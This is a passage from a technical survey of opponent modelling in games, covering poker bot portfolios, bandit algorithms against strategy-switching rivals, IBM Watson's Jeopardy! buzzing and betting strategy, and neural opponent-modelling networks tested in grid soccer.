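The small portfolio did best in the first test and tied with the large one in the second, where the small portfolio had no response made specifically for nine of the mimics. But a single fixed response to the pooled data achieved about 85% of the improvement over near-equilibrium play in both tests, so most of the gain came from knowing how poker programs tend to play, and the rest came from adapting during the match.

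The researchers then played both portfolios against the programs from the 2011 competition. Calamari, the original winner, had averaged 0.276, and the Alberta group's entry had come third with 0.224. The small portfolio averaged 0.317 and would have won. The large one averaged 0.290, too close to Calamari's score to be sure it would also have won. None of the responses used data from 2011, but four of the opponents had the same names as programs in the 2010 data, so the field was not entirely new.

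Results in later competitions were mixed. In 2012 the group's portfolio came fourth in limit hold'em, winning 0.007 big blinds per hand, while the winner made only 0.029. Bard suggests that most entrants may have played close enough to equilibrium to leave little to exploit. The organisers added deliberately weak programs the next year.

In 2013 the group also entered a near-equilibrium program in a separate limit event. Against the eight opponents that both programs faced, the portfolio averaged 0.149 and the near-equilibrium program 0.131. The portfolio won more from weak players but lost 0.037 to marv, while the near-equilibrium program won 0.015 from it. Marv came first in the portfolio's event without adapting to its opponents. It was a neural network that Marv Andersen had trained to imitate previous winners. Calamari and the 2014 winner were also neural networks trained this way.

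The no-limit portfolio of 2013 offers better evidence that choosing among strategies protects a player. It combined a near-equilibrium strategy with one counter-strategy built from pooled data. In the group's own tests, that counter-strategy lost more than 0.5 big blinds per hand to several near-equilibrium programs, but in the competition the portfolio never lost as much as 0.2 to any opponent. Bard thinks the portfolio probably shifted towards the near-equilibrium strategy, though the competition did not record which strategy it was using.

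The portfolio averaged 1.474 against this field, compared with 0.472 for the group's near-equilibrium entry. About 83% of the portfolio's total came from two opponents that lost several times more than they would have by folding every hand. The official scoring capped winnings from any one opponent at 0.75, and under that rule the portfolio averaged 0.297 and the near-equilibrium entry 0.268.

### Habits nobody prepared for

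In the 2014 limit competition, a weak program called chump9 lost 0.984 big blinds per hand to another entrant, Slugathorus, but only 0.272 to the Alberta portfolio. Bard suspects that none of the portfolio's four responses was well suited to exploiting chump9's mistakes. If so, a longer match would not have helped much. An agent that models its opponent explicitly, however, could in principle work out a new response, given enough hands.

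Building a portfolio also requires records of past play, and *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* rules the method out where no such records exist. Someone preparing to play a particular person is unlikely to have millions of hands from similar people with all the cards visible.

### Rivals who switch

UCB1's guarantee depends on each response keeping the same average result throughout the match. An opponent can break that assumption by changing strategy, even without having planned a trap. Ganzfried and Sun describe a player whose hands happen to make them look cautious, and who notices this and starts betting more aggressively to exploit it.

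Exp4's guarantee holds even if the rival changes, but it compares the player with the best single response for the whole match. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously* (2026) calls the shortfall against that response static regret. Suppose that in a 3,000-hand match, response A earns 0.3 units per hand and B earns nothing until the rival changes strategy halfway through, after which B earns 0.3 and A earns nothing. Playing either response throughout earns 450 units, while switching from A to B at the right moment earns 900. Because A is 450 units ahead when the rival changes, Exp4 with Bard and colleagues' setting for η, ignoring luck, gives B less than a tenth of the play for the next 1,200 hands, when only 300 remain.

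The EXP3.S algorithm recovers faster because it returns a little weight to every option after each round. *Adversarial Bandits Against Arbitrary Strategies* (2022) bounds how far it can fall short of a benchmark that may switch options S times. With K options and T rounds, the bound grows roughly as √(SKT), so four times as many switches double it.

Watching the opponent's actions can reveal a change much sooner than watching the winnings. By the earlier formula, a fall in average winnings from 0.3 to 0 takes about 1,070 hands to detect. If the opponent goes from raising on 30% of decisions to raising on 60%, about ten decisions are enough to detect the change.

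Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Greedy When Sure and Conservative When Uncertain About the Opponents*, use both kinds of evidence. Before play, they train one neural network to summarise a rival's strategy as a short vector, and a second to play a best response to the rival that the vector describes. This replaces a list of separate responses with one that varies continuously. During play, the program uses the rival's behaviour to update its estimate of the vector. A bandit algorithm then chooses between the resulting response and a fixed conservative strategy. If the estimate is wrong, the response does badly and the bandit algorithm chooses the conservative strategy more often.

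Fu and colleagues prove that this choice has a better regret guarantee than always using either strategy, and report better results than earlier methods. They tested the program in Kuhn poker and the chase game predator-prey, against rivals from training, new rivals, mixtures of the two, and rivals that adapted. *Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies* uses a similar design and tests it in Kuhn poker and a grid version of predator-prey. Handling a new rival is much easier in Kuhn poker than in Texas hold'em, because the first player in Kuhn poker needs only six responses to fully exploit every sensible opponent.

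## How Watson decided when to buzz on Jeopardy!

Bard and colleagues prepared each poker counter-strategy from millions of hands played by one program. IBM had no comparable data on the people who would face Watson, its question-answering computer, on *Jeopardy!*, the American quiz show. In practice matches, each former contestant played only two or three games against it. The researchers therefore used records of old episodes to model contestants as a population. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013) describes how they used those models to decide when Watson should buzz and how much it should bet.

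Three players compete over two rounds of 30 clues, with each clue worth a set number of dollars. Players can buzz only after the host finishes reading the clue aloud, and the first to buzz answers. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and reopens the clue to the others, which is called the rebound. Three clues are Daily Doubles, which only the player who picked them may answer, after placing a bet. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue on which each player secretly bets any part of their score. A leader who enters Final Jeopardy with more than twice the second player's score has a lockout and can lose only by betting too much.

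Unlike quiz bowl players, who choose when to interrupt a question, Jeopardy! players only decide whether to try to buzz in. Gondek (2010) explains in *How Watson "sees," "hears," and "speaks" to play Jeopardy!* that Watson received an electronic signal when buzzing opened, then pressed an ordinary buzzer with a mechanical thumb. The best human players anticipate that moment, so they can buzz before any player who waits for the signal. Watson also sometimes had no answer ready in time to decide. When it did, it buzzed consistently fast, which David Ferrucci of IBM said in PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011) let it dominate the buzzer over a whole game. This speed helped only if Watson could tell when its answer was likely to be right.

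### A population of contestants

Tesauro and colleagues took their data from about 3,000 episodes in J! Archive, a privately maintained record of the show. For every ordinary clue, their simulator draws at random which players try to buzz and which of them know the answer. Each contestant has an attempt rate, which is how often they try to buzz, and a precision, which is how often they are right on the clues they try. The researchers fitted three versions of the contestant model, for opponents of different strength.

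| | Average contestant | Champion | Grand champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in the data | all in regular games | 100 best | 10 best |
| Attempt rate | 61% | 80% | 85.5% |
| Precision | 87% | 89% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy on Daily Doubles | 64% | 75% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy in Final Jeopardy | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| Watson's chance of winning the buzz against two such players | 80% | 73% | 70% |

Average contestants are nearly as precise as the best ones, but they try far fewer clues.

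The archive shows who answered a clue but not who pressed the buzzer too late, so the researchers could not count attempts directly. They simulated many combinations of settings and kept the one that best reproduced how often each of seven outcomes occurred, from nobody buzzing to all three players answering wrongly. The producers had the real counts but did not publish them until January 2022, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The Big Lead's *'Jeopardy!' Is Now Releasing Daily Box Scores* reports that in one game won by Amy Schneider, a 40-day champion, she tried to buzz 46 times and her two opponents tried 57 times between them. A game has at most 57 ordinary clues, so Schneider tried to buzz on about 81% of them and her opponents on an average of 50%, not far from the fitted rates for a champion and an average contestant.

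The same game also casts doubt on the model's assumption that all human players are equally likely to win a contested buzz. Schneider won the buzz on 32 of 46 attempts, while the opponents won it on only 19 of 57.

The model also includes correlations between human players. Both buzzing and being right have a correlation of about 0.2 between two players, because people tend to know the same things. A contestant who is normally right 87% of the time is therefore right only about 70% of the time when a rival would get the clue wrong. But a wrong answer can help the next player. If a clue asks for a New Jersey university and "Princeton" is wrong, the answer is almost certainly Rutgers. Tesauro and colleagues suspect that shared knowledge alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3 and that such hints reduce it by 0.1. They treated Watson's errors as independent of human ones.

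### Why the first buzz can be a bad bet

Watson estimated its confidence in its best answer and tried to buzz if that confidence exceeded a threshold. The default threshold was about 50%, which many contestants in the practice games thought was too low. They were right that buzzing at 50% confidence makes Watson's position slightly worse on average, because its expected score doesn't change but a wrong answer gives the others a chance to score. But staying silent makes its position even worse, because the others can then answer without competition from Watson.

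The best threshold early in the game is in fact below 50%. Let G be the increase in a player's chance of winning the game after a right answer, and let N be the change if the player stays silent. N is negative, because the others may score. A wrong answer costs about G, plus roughly another N when the others get their turn. If someone else wins the buzz, the result is the same as staying silent, so the player only needs to consider what happens after winning it. With confidence c, buzzing is at least as good as silence when

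cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N

which rearranges to

c ≥ G / (2G − N)

For an early $1,000 clue between average contestants, G is 3.25 percentage points and N is −0.86 in simulations. The threshold is then 3.25/7.36, or 44%. If the other contestants never answered, N would be zero and the threshold would be 50%.

Not buzzing hurts a player more against stronger opponents, but the effect is small. Tesauro and colleagues also derive a simplified formula that uses score differences in place of winning chances and ignores correlations. For a player of ordinary buzzer speed, it gives a confidence threshold for buzzing of 43.4% against average contestants. With the attempt rates and precision of stronger players, the threshold falls to 42.8% against champions and 42.3% against grand champions. Early in a game, even a large error in the opponent model would therefore hardly change which clues a player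 should try.

The correlation between players matters much more on the rebound, after an opponent has answered incorrectly. The table gives simulated buzzing thresholds for a human player on an early $1,000 clue, stated as the player's confidence before anyone answered.

| | First buzz | After one wrong answer | After two wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.2 between players | 44% | 67–68% | 78% |
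| Independent players | 44% | 49–50% | 53% |

A rival's wrong answer is a sign that the clue is harder than it looked. A player who was 80% sure at first should be only about 50% sure after two rivals have missed. The player still needs roughly even odds to buzz, so buzzing after two misses requires an initial confidence of about 80%.

The high rebound thresholds are therefore advice for human contestants. Watson was closer to the second row, assuming its errors were independent of its opponents' errors. It also kept the default 50% threshold for the first buzz during most of the game. Tesauro and colleagues defend this as prudent, because Watson was slightly overconfident around that level and its wrong answers there often helped opponents find the right one.

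### The last clues before Final Jeopardy

Near the end of a game, a few hundred dollars can decide whether a player still has any chance of winning. For the last five clues, Watson replaced the default with a threshold calculated for the exact scores. The calculation is simplest when both opponents have already answered wrongly. If W is Watson's chance of winning the game after each result,

threshold = (W if silent − W if wrong) / (W if right − W if wrong)

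With made-up chances of 50% after a right answer, 30% after silence and 20% after a wrong answer, the threshold is 10/30, or 33%.

The first buzz is harder to decide, because an opponent may win it or answer on the rebound. One clue can change the three scores in 20 ways. For each outcome, Watson's program simulated the remaining clues and Final Jeopardy many times using the contestant model, and counted how often Watson won. It then worked backwards from the rebounds to the first buzz, weighting each branch by the chance that the opponents would try to buzz, win the buzz and answer correctly. The program had to start before Watson had found an answer, so it compared buzzing with not buzzing at every confidence level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

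An exact solution would repeat this comparison at every later clue, a method called dynamic programming. That was too slow with two or more clues still to come, so Watson made the exact comparison only for the current clue and simulated play for the rest. This took a second or two and usually gave a threshold within about 5% of the exact one.

Tesauro and colleagues give an example in which the last clue is worth $2,000 and the opponents have $13,000 and $6,600. Watson needs more than $26,000 for a lockout, or more than $30,000 if the opponent with $13,000 answers the clue correctly.

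| Watson's score | If right | If wrong | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23,000 | $25,000 | $21,000 | never buzz |
| $25,000 | $27,000 | $23,000 | buzz at any confidence |
| $27,000 | $29,000 | $25,000 | take some risk |
| $29,000 | $31,000 | $27,000 | buzz at any confidence |

If Watson has $25,000, a right answer secures the lockout. A wrong answer leaves its chance of winning the same as staying silent would, because in both cases the second player needs to get Final Jeopardy right and have Watson miss it. The threshold is therefore zero. At $29,000, Watson already has a lockout unless the second player answers, and a wrong answer from Watson doesn't change that. At $27,000, a wrong answer loses the lockout, so Watson has to weigh that risk against the chance of the second player answering.

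If Watson has $23,000, a right answer is not enough for a lockout. A wrong answer drops Watson to $21,000, and if the second player then answers correctly, they have $15,000, more than two thirds of Watson's score. The second player can then make a small bet in Final Jeopardy and win whenever Watson misses, provided Watson has bet enough to stay ahead if the second player doubles their score. The second player did not have this option before the clue.

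Watson's confidence threshold for buzzing is 12% if it has slightly less than the leading opponent's $13,000 and 65% if it has slightly more. A player just below half the leader's score may have to buzz even when its confidence is low. Suppose Watson has $4,000, the leader has $10,000 and the last clue is worth $1,200. Watson will be locked out unless it answers this clue correctly, so it should buzz with any answer it has.

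The advice is reversed for a player with just over half the leader's score, and a former champion got this wrong in one practice game. Watson had $25,200 and the champion had $12,800, with one $2,000 clue left before Final Jeopardy. Watson buzzed first, answered wrong and fell to $23,200. The champion then buzzed on the rebound, also answered wrong and fell to $10,800, less than half of Watson's score. Staying silent would have kept the champion in the game. A right answer would not have helped, because at $14,800 the champion would still have needed to get Final Jeopardy right and have Watson miss. Buzzing before Watson answered would have made sense, though, because a right answer from Watson would have locked the champion out.

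Sometimes the best play is to answer wrongly on purpose. If the second player enters Final Jeopardy with exactly half the leader's score, the leader can guarantee at least a tie by betting nothing, and a tie counts as a win for both. The second player can then bet everything and tie with a correct answer. Suppose the leader has $18,800, the second player has $10,000 and the last clue before Final Jeopardy is worth $1,200. If the leader misses and falls to $17,600, the second player should buzz and miss too, to reach $8,800. Positions that allow this come up about once a season, and usually a player misplays them and spoils the tie.

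### How well the simulator predicted real games

Watson played 55 practice games in the autumn of 2010 against people who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions. Before the games, the researchers predicted the results using the champion model and guesses about how fast and aggressive these players would be.

| | Predicted | Actual, with standard error |
|---|---|---|
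| Games Watson won | 72.4% | 70.9% ± 6.1 |
| Games Watson won by lockout | 50.2% | 54.5% ± 6.7 |
| Games Watson led before Final Jeopardy | 80.6% | 89.1% ± 4.2 |
| Clues Watson chose | 51.6% | 50.0% ± 0.9 |
| Watson's average final score | $24,950 | $23,900 ± 1,900 |
| Opponents' average final score | $12,630 | $12,400 ± 1,000 |

The agreement is good for a simulator that ignores what the clues are about. But 55 games are too few to test it precisely, since 39 wins would be consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 59% to 83%. The model's estimate of how often Watson led before Final Jeopardy was also about two standard errors too low. Adjusting the model afterwards to fit the games did not improve its predictions overall. These totals cannot be used to check the buzz thresholds themselves, since a player with somewhat different thresholds could have produced similar results.

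Watson won 50% of simulated games when it used simple rules for its decisions and 70% when it used all the calculated strategies. Most of the improvement came from decisions other than when to buzz. Better betting on Daily Doubles added more than 6 percentage points, better clue selection added 3 to 9, and better betting in Final Jeopardy added 3. The researchers had no comparison for endgame buzzing, so they offered a "conservative guess" that it added 0.5 to 1 point. These gains also depend on people behaving like the models Watson's strategies were designed to beat.

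In Final Jeopardy, Watson used a best response to the bets in the archive. Tesauro and colleagues considered a Nash equilibrium but thought it far-fetched that average contestants would play one. A best response is predictable, but they accepted this because a contestant would see no more than about five of Watson's games. When they replaced the real players' bets with Watson's in 2,092 past games, the win rate rose from 65.3% to 67.9% for leaders and from 28.2% to 34.4% for players in second place. *Watson's wagering strategies* (Tesauro, 2011) compares some of these decisions to rock-paper-scissors because each player tries to predict the others' predictions.

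The researchers did not always trust the model. If the second player makes the small bet that wins whenever the leader misses, the leader can sometimes counter with a small bet too. Whether this helps the leader depends on how often second-placed players bet small, and the archive had only a few hundred examples for each type of situation. In an earlier series of 73 practice games against average contestants, the team stopped Watson from making the counter-bet. It would have been the best response to the model in five games, but the second player did not bet small in any of them.

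### What Watson did not learn about its opponents

The researchers chose the contestant model before each match, and Watson did not update it during play. Watson's calculations changed with the scores and remaining clues, but its estimates of how often an opponent would buzz and be right stayed the same. It would have used the same buzzing thresholds against an opponent who tried every clue as against one who tried half of them. The model also did not account for opponents adjusting their buzzing to the score, even in endgames where a sensible player would.

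During a game, Watson learned mostly about its own ability. It used the correct answers revealed after each clue to refine its interpretation of a category, and its accuracy rose by about 4% from the first clue in a category to the last. It also revised its estimate of how well it was doing in that category. But it could not hear, so it could not use an opponent's answer to reconsider its own, according to Lenchner in *Knowing what it knows*.

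The researchers wrote one expected change in behaviour into the models in advance. Contestants in the archive usually bet cautiously on Daily Doubles, rarely more than $5,000. Tesauro and colleagues expected strong players to see that cautious betting would not work against Watson, so they had the champion models bet nearly everything unless a win was close to certain. They were right, and models based on the archive alone would have predicted the wrong bets.

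The simulator also left out winning streaks. *Does the Hot Hand Really Exist?* (Levitt, 2025) reports that Sridhar Narayanan and Tony Kukavica examined 230,000 Jeopardy! questions and found that contestants were 1% to 8% more likely to be right when on a streak. This effect would have made little difference to early buzzing, because in the simplified formula, raising both opponents' precision from 87% to 94% lowers the threshold by only about one percentage point.

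Learning an individual opponent's attempt rate during a game would have been difficult. Watson could detect only who buzzed in first. Even if it had detected every press of the buzzer, an attempt rate estimated at 80% from 57 clues would have had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The televised match in February 2011, against the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, did not test the endgame thresholds, because by the last five clues Watson was certain to win whether or not it buzzed. It won by $77,147 to $24,000 and $21,600 over two games.

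## How the deep reinforcement opponent network works

Watson's designers worked out by hand how contestants' habits should affect the decision to buzz. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network instead. Their deep reinforcement opponent network, or DRON, receives a summary of the rival's actions so far and learns from its own results how to respond. They tested it on quiz bowl and on a small soccer game, where the source of the improvement is easier to see.

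### What an action is worth

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. For each state s (its situation at a given moment) and action a, the program estimates a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the total future reward it can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. Each reward in that total is multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step it is delayed, and He and colleagues set γ to 0.9.

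Q-learning finds these values by trial and error. When the program takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new state, and α sets the size of the correction. In soccer, a player next to an open goal can score 1 point with one step, so that step is worth 1. From one square further back, the right step is worth 0.9. If the program's current estimate for that step is 0.5 and α is 0.1, taking it once raises the estimate to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.54. Over many games, the values spread backwards from the goal, and the program doesn't need to be given the rules. During training it sometimes acts at random, because it cannot learn about actions it never tries.

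Most games have too many states for a table of Q-values. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead takes a description of the state and outputs a Q-value for every action. Training reduces the squared difference between its output and the target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′). The program keeps its past moves in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, so the latest moves don't dominate training. An older copy of the network computes the targets, which would otherwise shift with every update.

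### When the rival changes

Q-learning assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same chances of leading to each result. A rival with a fixed strategy is compatible with this. If π(o | s) is the probability that the rival takes action o in state s, the player's chance of reaching s′ is

T(s, a, s′) = Σ π(o | s) × T(s, a, o, s′)

where the sum runs over the rival's actions. As long as π stays the same, the player can treat the rival as part of the environment, and ordinary Q-learning is enough. If the rival changes its strategy, these chances change even though the rules of the game have not. The program then has to unlearn its old values, while its replay memory still holds moves from games against the old strategy.

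A made-up example shows how ignoring the change can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the program has the ball and can step forward or go round the rival. If it steps forward and the rival steps into the same square, it loses the ball and its expected reward is −0.5. If the rival doesn't, the program gets past and its expected reward is 0.9. Going round has an expected reward of 0.4 in either case. If the rival steps in with probability p, stepping forward has an expected reward of 0.9 − 1.4p, so it is the better choice when p is below about 0.36.

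Suppose an attacking rival steps in 70% of the time and a defending one 10% of the time. Stepping forward is worth −0.08 against the attacker and 0.76 against the defender. A program that meets both equally often and cannot tell them apart learns that stepping forward is worth 0.34 on average. It always goes round, and gives up 0.36 whenever the rival is defending.

He and colleagues therefore make the Q-value depend on the rival's strategy. If the program knew that the rival was about to take action o, the value of its own action a would be

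Q(s, a, o) = Σ T(s, a, o, s′) × [R(s, a, o, s′) + γ × value of s′]

where the sum runs over the possible next states, R is the reward, and the last term is what the program expects to earn from s′ against this rival. But both players move at once, so the program has to average over what the rival might do:

Q(s, a) = Σ π(o | s) × Q(s, a, o)

For the step forward against the attacker, this is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.08.

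Vexbot calculated the expected value of each action from recorded frequencies of its opponent's play. The deep reinforcement opponent network (DRON) estimates expected values too, in the form of Q-values, but it learns to do so directly from the opponent's record. This makes it a form of implicit modelling, because it doesn't predict the opponent's actions as a separate step. He He and colleagues, who designed DRON, were wary of a separate prediction, partly because it is not clear how to choose actions when the prediction is unreliable.

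### Joining the record to the state, or weighting experts

Both versions of DRON begin with two small networks. One turns the description of the state into a vector h_s, and the other turns the opponent's record into a vector h_o.

The joined version, DRON-concat, places the two vectors end to end and passes the result through further layers, which output the Q-values. Those layers must learn how the rival's habits and the position interact. A single linear layer could not represent this interaction because, for a given rival, it would add the same bonus to an action's Q-value in every position. For example, a defending rival would raise the value of stepping forward by the same amount whether it was in the next square or across the field.

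The mixture version, DRON-MoE, builds the averaging into the network. It has K "experts", each of which computes a full set of Q-values from the state alone. A gate reads only the rival's record and decides how much weight each expert gets:

Q_i(s, ·) = f(W_i h_s + b_i)

w = softmax(f(W_o h_o + b_o))

Q(s, a) = w_1 Q_1(s, a) + … + w_K Q_K(s, a)

The network learns the numbers in W and b during training. The softmax function turns any K numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The paper specifies that f replaces negative numbers with zero. If this is taken literally, the experts could not predict a negative reward, so a likely loss would look no worse than a draw.

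Suppose one expert has learned the right values against the attacker in the example (−0.08 for stepping forward, 0.4 for going round) and another has learned the right values against the defender (0.76 and 0.4). If the gate gives the attacker's expert 90% of the weight, stepping forward is worth 0.004, so the program goes round. If the gate gives that expert 20%, stepping forward is worth 0.592, so the program steps forward. The program switches to going round when the weight on the attacker's expert rises above 43%.

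The network only loosely matches the averaging formula. In the formula, the probability of each rival action depends on the position, but the gate is not given the position as input. The experts are therefore better suited to representing whole styles of play than single moves, and He and colleagues describe each one as capturing a type of opponent strategy. Nobody has to define these types, because training adjusts the experts and the gate together using only the error in the final Q-value. Bard and colleagues instead prepared their poker responses before the match and only chose among them during it. He and colleagues suggest imitating that approach by starting each expert as a copy of a network trained against one particular rival.

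DRON chooses an action by computing the Q-values once and picking the action with the highest value, without searching ahead. Later programs combine opponent models with tree search, which works through possible continuations of the game. *BRExIt* (2022) uses learned opponent models inside the search, and *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) pairs a transformer with search at decision time.

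### The rival's record and the extra training signals

In the soccer game, 15 numbers describe the state: the players' positions, the edges of the field, the goals and who has the ball. The rival's record shows how often the rival has moved towards the player, away from the player, towards the player's goal or towards its own goal, how often it has stayed still, its latest move, and how often the player has lost the ball to it. The researchers told reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICML that the record starts afresh in every game, and that they designed this summary by hand because a short window of raw actions might hold too little history.

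The gate therefore has almost no information in the first few moves. This matters against the attacking rival, which finished games against a randomly moving player in only about 10 steps on average.

DRON can also be trained on the rival's actions or type, in addition to the reward. The network that reads the record then has a second output, which predicts either the rival's current action or its type, and the training error covers both the Q-values and this prediction. Both use the vector h_o, so training the prediction also makes h_o better at distinguishing kinds of rival. The program needs the true action or type only during training. Its choice of action never depends directly on the prediction, so the Q-values can still compensate for a poor one.

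### A soccer rival with two modes

The game takes place on a 6 by 9 grid. Each player can move in four directions or stand still. If both move to the same square, the one with the ball loses it. A player wins by carrying the ball into the other side's goal, and the game is a draw after 100 steps without a goal.

The rival follows fixed rules and picks one of two modes at random before each game. In attack mode, it beat a randomly moving player in 99.86% of 5,000 games. In defence mode, it won 31.8% and drew 58.4%, and games averaged about 82 steps.

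He and colleagues trained each network for fifty rounds and played 5,000 test games after each round. Over the last ten rounds, the mixture network averaged a reward of 0.675, the joined network 0.660, and a plain DQN that did not receive the rival's record 0.616. They also tested the networks against each mode separately, along with two plain DQNs, each trained against only one mode. The last column of the table is the simple average of the other two.

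| Network | Against attackers | Against defenders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN, trained only against attackers | 0.897 | 0.480 | 0.689 |
| Plain DQN, trained only against defenders | −0.272 | 0.504 | 0.116 |
| Plain DQN, trained against both | 0.811 | 0.498 | 0.655 |
| DRON, joined | 0.875 | 0.493 | 0.684 |
| DRON, mixture | 0.870 | 0.486 | 0.678 |

He and colleagues treat 0.897 and 0.504 as upper bounds because each comes from a network that specialised in one type of opponent. Against attackers, the mixture network closed about two thirds of the gap between the plain DQN and the upper bound. Against defenders, it scored 0.01 lower than the plain DQN, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

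Extra training signals slightly raised the joined network's average over the last ten rounds, from 0.660 to 0.672 when it also predicted actions and to 0.669 when it predicted the mode. The mixture network did no better with either signal. Changing the number of experts from two to four made no significant difference, which is not surprising with only two kinds of rival.

### How much of the gain came from knowing the rival

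The plain DQN never sees the rival's record, so the comparison mixes the benefits of extra information and better design. The joined network helps separate the two because it is close to a plain DQN with the record added. It accounts for 0.044 of the mixture network's 0.059 advantage, which leaves 0.015 for the mixture design. *Double Deep Q-Learning in Opponent Modeling* (2022), which used an updated form of DQN, also found that a mixture network did better than a plain one on two tasks. It calls the result natural because the mixture network had information about the rival that the plain one lacked.

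In the first row of the table, a DQN trained only against attackers averaged 0.689 over the two modes, at least as much as either version of DRON. It had no record of the rival and could not adapt to it. Using the right specialist in every game would give the best possible average, 0.70, so telling the two modes apart could add only about 0.01 in this game. This suggests that one well-trained fixed strategy could achieve most of DRON's gain over the plain DQN.

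The plain DQN's difficulty seems to have been finding that strategy while training against both modes. Its best round scored 0.664, only 0.035 below the mixture network's best of 0.699. Its results also varied more from round to round than DRON's, though DRON's still varied. One of ICML's reviewers was concerned about such swings.

The game also has very little hidden information compared with poker. Both players can see the whole field, and the only unknowns are the rival's mode and the move it is making at the same moment. The tests on quiz bowl used records of real people, whose habits vary much more than the rival's.

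### Learning the rival's habits from images

He et al. suggested replacing the hand-made record with one that a network learns. *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems* (Hong, Su et al., 2018) did this in a similar soccer game, using images of the field. Its network, DPIQN, takes the last 12 images as input. One branch predicts the rival's next action, and the vector it uses for this prediction summarises the rival's policy. The network multiplies that vector, number by number, with a vector describing the position. Multiplying the vectors instead of adding them allows the same habit to matter a great deal in one position and not at all in another.

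Predicting the rival is now a required part of training. The network minimises

λ × (error in the Q-values) + (error in the prediction), where λ = 1/√(error in the prediction)

A network that gives the five actions equal probability has a prediction error of about 1.61, which makes λ about 0.8. Once the error falls to 0.04, λ is 5. Training therefore focuses first on predicting the rival's behaviour and later on the network's own Q-values. A second version, DRPIQN, receives one image at a time and carries information from one step to the next in memory.

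| Average reward | Mode picked at random | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN, trained against both | −0.063 | −0.850 | 0.000 |
| Plain DQN, trained only against attackers | 0.312 | 0.658 | 0.113 |
| Plain DQN, trained only against defenders | −0.081 | −1.000 | 0.959 |
| DPIQN | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.986 |
| DRPIQN | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

These gains are much larger than DRON's, but the plain DQN is also much weaker here than in He and colleagues' test. The scores are also inconsistent across columns. A network that averages −0.850 against attackers and 0 against defenders should average about −0.43 against an even mix, but the reported score is −0.063. DPIQN scores higher against the mix than against either mode alone, which is very unlikely to be luck over 100,000 games. The conditions of the three tests must have differed.

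DPIQN scored 0.989 against attackers, while a specialist, a plain DQN trained only against attackers, scored 0.658. The specialist did not need to work out the rival's mode, so identifying the mode cannot explain the difference. Learning to predict the rival, or the different network design, must have made the game itself easier to learn.

Hong and colleagues also compared versions of DPIQN with and without the prediction error and the changing λ. All reached about the same reward by the end of training, but the full version got there much faster and more steadily.

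In another test, the rival switched between attack and defence every 4 to 10 steps, which it had never done in training. DPIQN still averaged 0.909 and DRPIQN 0.947. DRON was motivated by rivals that change strategy, and this test matches that problem more closely than DRON's own soccer game, where the opponent kept one mode throughout. But the test did not include a plain DQN for comparison, and a rival that keeps abandoning its plan may be easier to beat.

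### Better predictions or steadier training

Hong and colleagues' network takes the whole field as input during play, but in many games the rival's actions and observations are hidden. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced LIAM, which uses this hidden information only in training and infers it during play from what its own player can see. In poker, this would mean training on hands with all the cards face up and then playing with the rival's cards hidden.

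*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate like DRON's but criticises DRON's hand-made features and dependence on DQN. Its program, MIX, has four networks that learn to predict the rival's next action, what the rival can see, the future state of the game and the player's own future reward. MIX's gate combines these four descriptions of the situation into one vector that guides the choice of action, instead of mixing Q-values as DRON's gate does.

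They also ran the comparison that He and colleagues' soccer test lacks. In a food-gathering game, they replaced the gate with a version that joined the four vectors, so both versions had the same information. The gate did better, which supports the mixture design, though only in one setting. In Kuhn poker, MIX and LIAM outperformed the other methods. The gate relied most on the predictions of the future state and of what the rival can see, which includes the rival's card. A version that used only one of the four predictions did better than MIX in that game, but each prediction used alone did poorly in at least one of the four games tested. MIX also beat the other methods in a football simulation against six opponents.

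In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) tried to separate the value of predicting a rival from the effect on training. In their game, two players compete for food on an 11 by 11 grid and see only the squares near them. A transformer, a network that processes sequences, takes the player's recent observations and produces a map of where the rival is probably heading. This map is an extra input to a DQN. Petran and Edelkamp had to train the transformer beforehand on games between scripted players, because a DQN that starts with meaningless maps learns to ignore them and rarely recovers.

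After training, the researchers replaced the prediction map with zeros and tested the player again. If its results stayed the same, the player was not using the predictions. The table shows some of the results against the rival from training. In one-step training, the DQN uses the target described earlier, while in three-step training it counts the actual rewards from three steps before relying on its own estimate.

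| Food collected per game | Without the rival model | With the model | With the map blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered food, short sight, three-step training | 2.69 | 3.33 | 2.23 |
| Scattered food, longer sight, one-step training | 1.67 | 3.17 | 2.50 |
| Dense food, short sight, one-step training | 1.61 | 2.18 | 2.13 |

In the first row, the plain DQN trained well, and blanking the map removed the model's whole advantage, so the player was using the predictions. In the third row, one-step training worked poorly for the plain DQN, and the player with the model kept nearly all its advantage when the map was blanked, so the model had helped during training but contributed little during play. In the second row, the model helped somewhat during both.

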